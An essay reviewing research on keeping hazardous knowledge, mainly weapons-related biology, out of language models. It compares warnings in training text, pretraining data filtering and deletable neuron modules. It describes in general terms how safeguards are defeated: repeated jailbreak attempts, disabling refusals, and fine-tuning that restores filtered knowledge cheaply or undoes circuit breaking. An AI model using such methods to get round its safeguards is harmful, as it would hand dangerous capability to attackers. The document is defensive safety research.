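The obvious experiment would be to train one model on hazardous text with written warnings and another on the same text without them, then compare what the two can recall. None of the experiments by Slocum, Penman, Maini, Minder, Lee and their colleagues did this. Lee and colleagues came closest, but they used a learned token instead of a written warning, and their models already knew much of the material. The conclusion that a model would still learn a dangerous procedure despite a warning is therefore inferred from experiments on harmless claims, experiments with tags and the argument above.

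Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reached the same conclusion about tags in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They chose to remove hazardous documents rather than put quality tokens in front of them, reasoning that a model trained with such tokens still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak might bring out. They didn't test this.

Researchers could run the missing experiment safely with invented procedures, such as maintenance instructions for a machine that doesn't exist. They would train one model on the plain instructions, a second on the same instructions with danger warnings, and a third on warnings that leave out the steps. If the inference is right, the first two models should recall the steps about equally well once the researchers disable refusals, and the third should be unable to recall them.

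The scoring would need to do more than count correct answers, because a wrong answer can still reveal something useful. Lee and colleagues applied an unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress chosen knowledge, and the resulting model answered 91.2% of the open hazardous questions incorrectly. But at least one of three judge models found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the altered model's responses, twice the 6.9% for the model that had learned to refuse.

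### Criticism that leaves out the method

Compare two critical sentences about the clock:

- "A vandal wedged a broom behind the minute hand, and half the town missed the ferry."
- "A vandal stopped the clock, and half the town missed the ferry."

Both sentences present the act as harmful, but only the first teaches the method. The second protects the clock only because it leaves out the broom, so a neutral sentence that also left it out would protect the clock just as well.

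A small part of a technical text can carry much of its hazardous information. *Bergson* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 130 million tokens, mostly from papers on hazardous biology, a subject the model's developers had filtered out of its pretraining data. They estimated how much each token had helped the model on a test of that subject, deleted the most helpful 10% and trained again. The model's loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after deleting a random 10%. Adding a warning to the papers would have left the most helpful tokens in place.

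The figures don't show how much knowledge remained after the deletion. The method is also awkward for a developer who wants to avoid hazardous training altogether, since finding the helpful tokens meant training a model on them first.

In their experiments on removing medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier trained to mark whole phrases, because deleting only "catheter" from "insert the catheter" would leave part of the instruction. Replacing the marked tokens worked far better than deleting whole documents. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the medical performance of their largest token-filtered model, compared with about one thirtieth to match a document-filtered model. Medical facts often appear in documents about other subjects, which a document filter lets through.

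### Removing hazardous biology before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of removing text on a weapons-related subject from training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the text and others on a version without documents related to hazardous biology.

The filter flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 24,000 scientific papers. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak version differed only in the final stage, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, reducing the share removed there to about 5%. Running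 the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the weak filter 33.9%, where guessing gives 25%. In a harder format that didn't show the options together, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. Removing the documents had little effect on a broad exam, where the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the model with the weak filter 44.7%.

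The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtering therefore doesn't stop a model with a search tool from reading a dangerous page and explaining it, although the user could read that page too.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model became easier to attack after training on only the safest text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two studies removed different things. A model can write abuse or go along with a harmful request without any special information, so removing examples of such behaviour doesn't remove the ability. Precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't seen those documents can't easily work out the facts.

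To test this, they attacked the filtered model that Maini and colleagues trained. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered model, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. The test used small models, but it supports the distinction. Evidence that exposure to toxic text makes a model safer may therefore not apply to technical procedures.

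### Replacing the facts with false ones

The disclaimer experiments suggest that a model would still learn real instructions labeled "false" if they were plausible. O'Brien and colleagues tried a stronger measure, using a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and adding the results to the last stage of pretraining. One version contained errors meant to look plausible to a non-expert, while the other was changed so drastically that it was partly nonsensical.

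The false papers may have slowed relearning a little on multiple-choice questions, but overall they did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess answers. The researchers also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account. Slocum and colleagues had found that consistency was one of the most important factors in implanting a belief, so false papers that agreed with each other might work better.

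### Anthropic's filter and its successor

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on unfiltered text and the other on text without the documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a classifier had scored as harmful. They kept the number of documents equal within each pair by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool.

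At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the score fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly, so removal can be selective, but most of the measured advantage over guessing remained. Both scores are well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology part of the benchmark by choosing the longest answer, so the models may not have had much hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore any that was lost.

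Harmful text is also difficult to find. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they made some by having a model answer harmful and harmless questions. A large model with written instructions identified the harmful ones best. But when the researchers used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged in the real corpus, the combined filter slightly *increased* the pretrained model's hazardous score. A developer who adds warnings faces the same problem, because they must also identify which pages need them.

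*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by a team at AE Studio working with Anthropic, presents a way to train a model on hazardous text and later delete what it learned. The method adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on text about one of those subjects, the training code updates mainly the matching neurons and often freezes the rest of the network. Deleting those neurons afterwards removes most of the model's ability in that subject. The method builds on the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* of reserving parameters for marked text. It lets a company make several versions of a model from one training run. For example, a version for a vetted laboratory could keep neurons that the public version lacks.

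Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four restricted subjects. Deleting a subject's neurons worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and it resisted later fine-tuning about as well. When half the training data lacked subject labels, deletion removed more knowledge than filtering, apparently because unlabelled text still mainly updated the relevant neurons. Larger models lost more relative to a model with full knowledge, but they were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones.

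These experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary, and the company hasn't used the method in its production models. Anthropic gives the same reason for this research as for filtering, which is that refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous answers but leave the knowledge in the model.

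### When a refusal may be enough

A company may reply that a model can retain a procedure as long as it doesn't output it. This is reasonable for a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers. Users can only send it text and read its answers, while the company can screen both and close accounts. If warnings in pretraining make the model refuse more reliably, they strengthen one of several protections.

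The value of the other protections depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals 5% of the time, and an independent filter misses 5% of the resulting answers. One attempt in 400 then succeeds. The chance of at least one success is about 5% over 20 attempts, but 92% over 1,000. Real failures are rarely independent, since one disguise may get past both the model and the filter, but a company that relies on refusals still needs to detect repeated attempts. Removing the procedure also helps, because a successful attack then yields less.

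The reply fails for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can run the model without the company's filters and train it further. EleutherAI's researchers conclude in a blog post about their *Deep Ignorance* project that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors. When Minder and colleagues disabled refusals in their models, for example, the models lost their resistance to attacks. A hosted model is in the same position if somebody steals its weights.

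Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer has removed, but this is harder. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that leaves the knowledge in place and disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material.

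Filtering training data creates only a modest financial barrier to restoring what was removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with a suitable set of documents could undo the effects of O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100 in computing. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Withholding a class of proteins with possible dangerous uses made the models worse at tasks involving that class. Further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

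For someone attacking a filtered model, the documents may cost much more than the computing. The withheld protein sequences were mostly public, but O'Brien and colleagues note that creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and real weapons information should be harder to collect than harmless substitutes. If the model instead learned the procedure under a warning, the attacker doesn't need to find that information, because it is already in the weights, and only has to get the model to state it. I think this is the strongest practical reason not to rely on warnings in a downloadable model.

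Estimates of how long removal lasts also vary greatly with the test. Glarou and Jaggi undid medical filtering with far fewer tokens than the 300 million O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it may do partly by picking up the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether models could answer questions about hazardous facts. The models and filters differed too, so the token counts can't be compared directly.

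### Recognising misuse

Another reply is that a model needs to know about dangerous procedures to recognise requests for them. Results from Maini, Sam, Lee and their colleagues partly support this. In Lee and colleagues' tests, hazardous questions overlapped heavily with harmless ones from a neighbouring subject. A model with ordinary refusal training refused 97 of 166 harmless questions, while a model that had also learned the hazardous answers under a token refused 33.

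But a model doesn't always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer other requests. The models that had never seen the removed medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The researchers suspect that these models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough for refusing a whole subject, though not for finer distinctions within it. The same models were worse than an unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. (Models trained after *document* filtering did badly at the refusal task, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.)

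Knowledge therefore seems to matter most when a model has to refuse one question and answer a very similar one. Even then, the model may not need the complete procedure. A sentence about the vandal who stopped the clock can teach a model that stopping it is harmful without mentioning the broom. Warnings that describe a kind of misuse in general terms should work the same way. How much detail a model needs for precise refusals is an open question, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out too much has drawbacks.

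A company that hosts its model can also keep the detailed knowledge outside it, for example in a separate classifier that screens requests but never writes answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted database when it is working for a trusted user. If the weights are downloadable, training a model to recognise misuse gives little protection, because an attacker can train away the refusal and keep the model's ability to interpret the request.

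### From facts to a usable procedure

The last reply is that a model may know many hazardous facts without being able to help anyone build a weapon. The benchmarks can't settle this. O'Brien and colleagues say that their benchmark measures hazard-related factual knowledge, and that real capability may also depend on reasoning about images and using tools. Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody has established how a change in their scores translates into risk. A model that answers 80% of such questions may be much less useful to an attacker than one would expect from that score.

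The same uncertainty applies to filtering. A ten-point drop in score doesn't prove that filtering has made a model safe if a high score doesn't prove that the model could help in the first place. This is a reason for caution about every number in these studies, including the ones that favour removal.

It is also weaker for documents that set out a whole procedure, which are the most likely to receive a warning. The steps are already together and in order, so a model that can reproduce the text doesn't have to assemble them. Models can also build up knowledge from scattered facts. Rathi and Radford cite OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it.

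A company can test whether the facts a hosted model has learned would really help someone make a weapon, and withdraw the model if they would, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A model that knows only fragments of a procedure today may also become more useful later, if somebody connects it to better search tools or fine-tunes it on the missing parts. A warning attached to those fragments in pretraining wouldn't prevent either.
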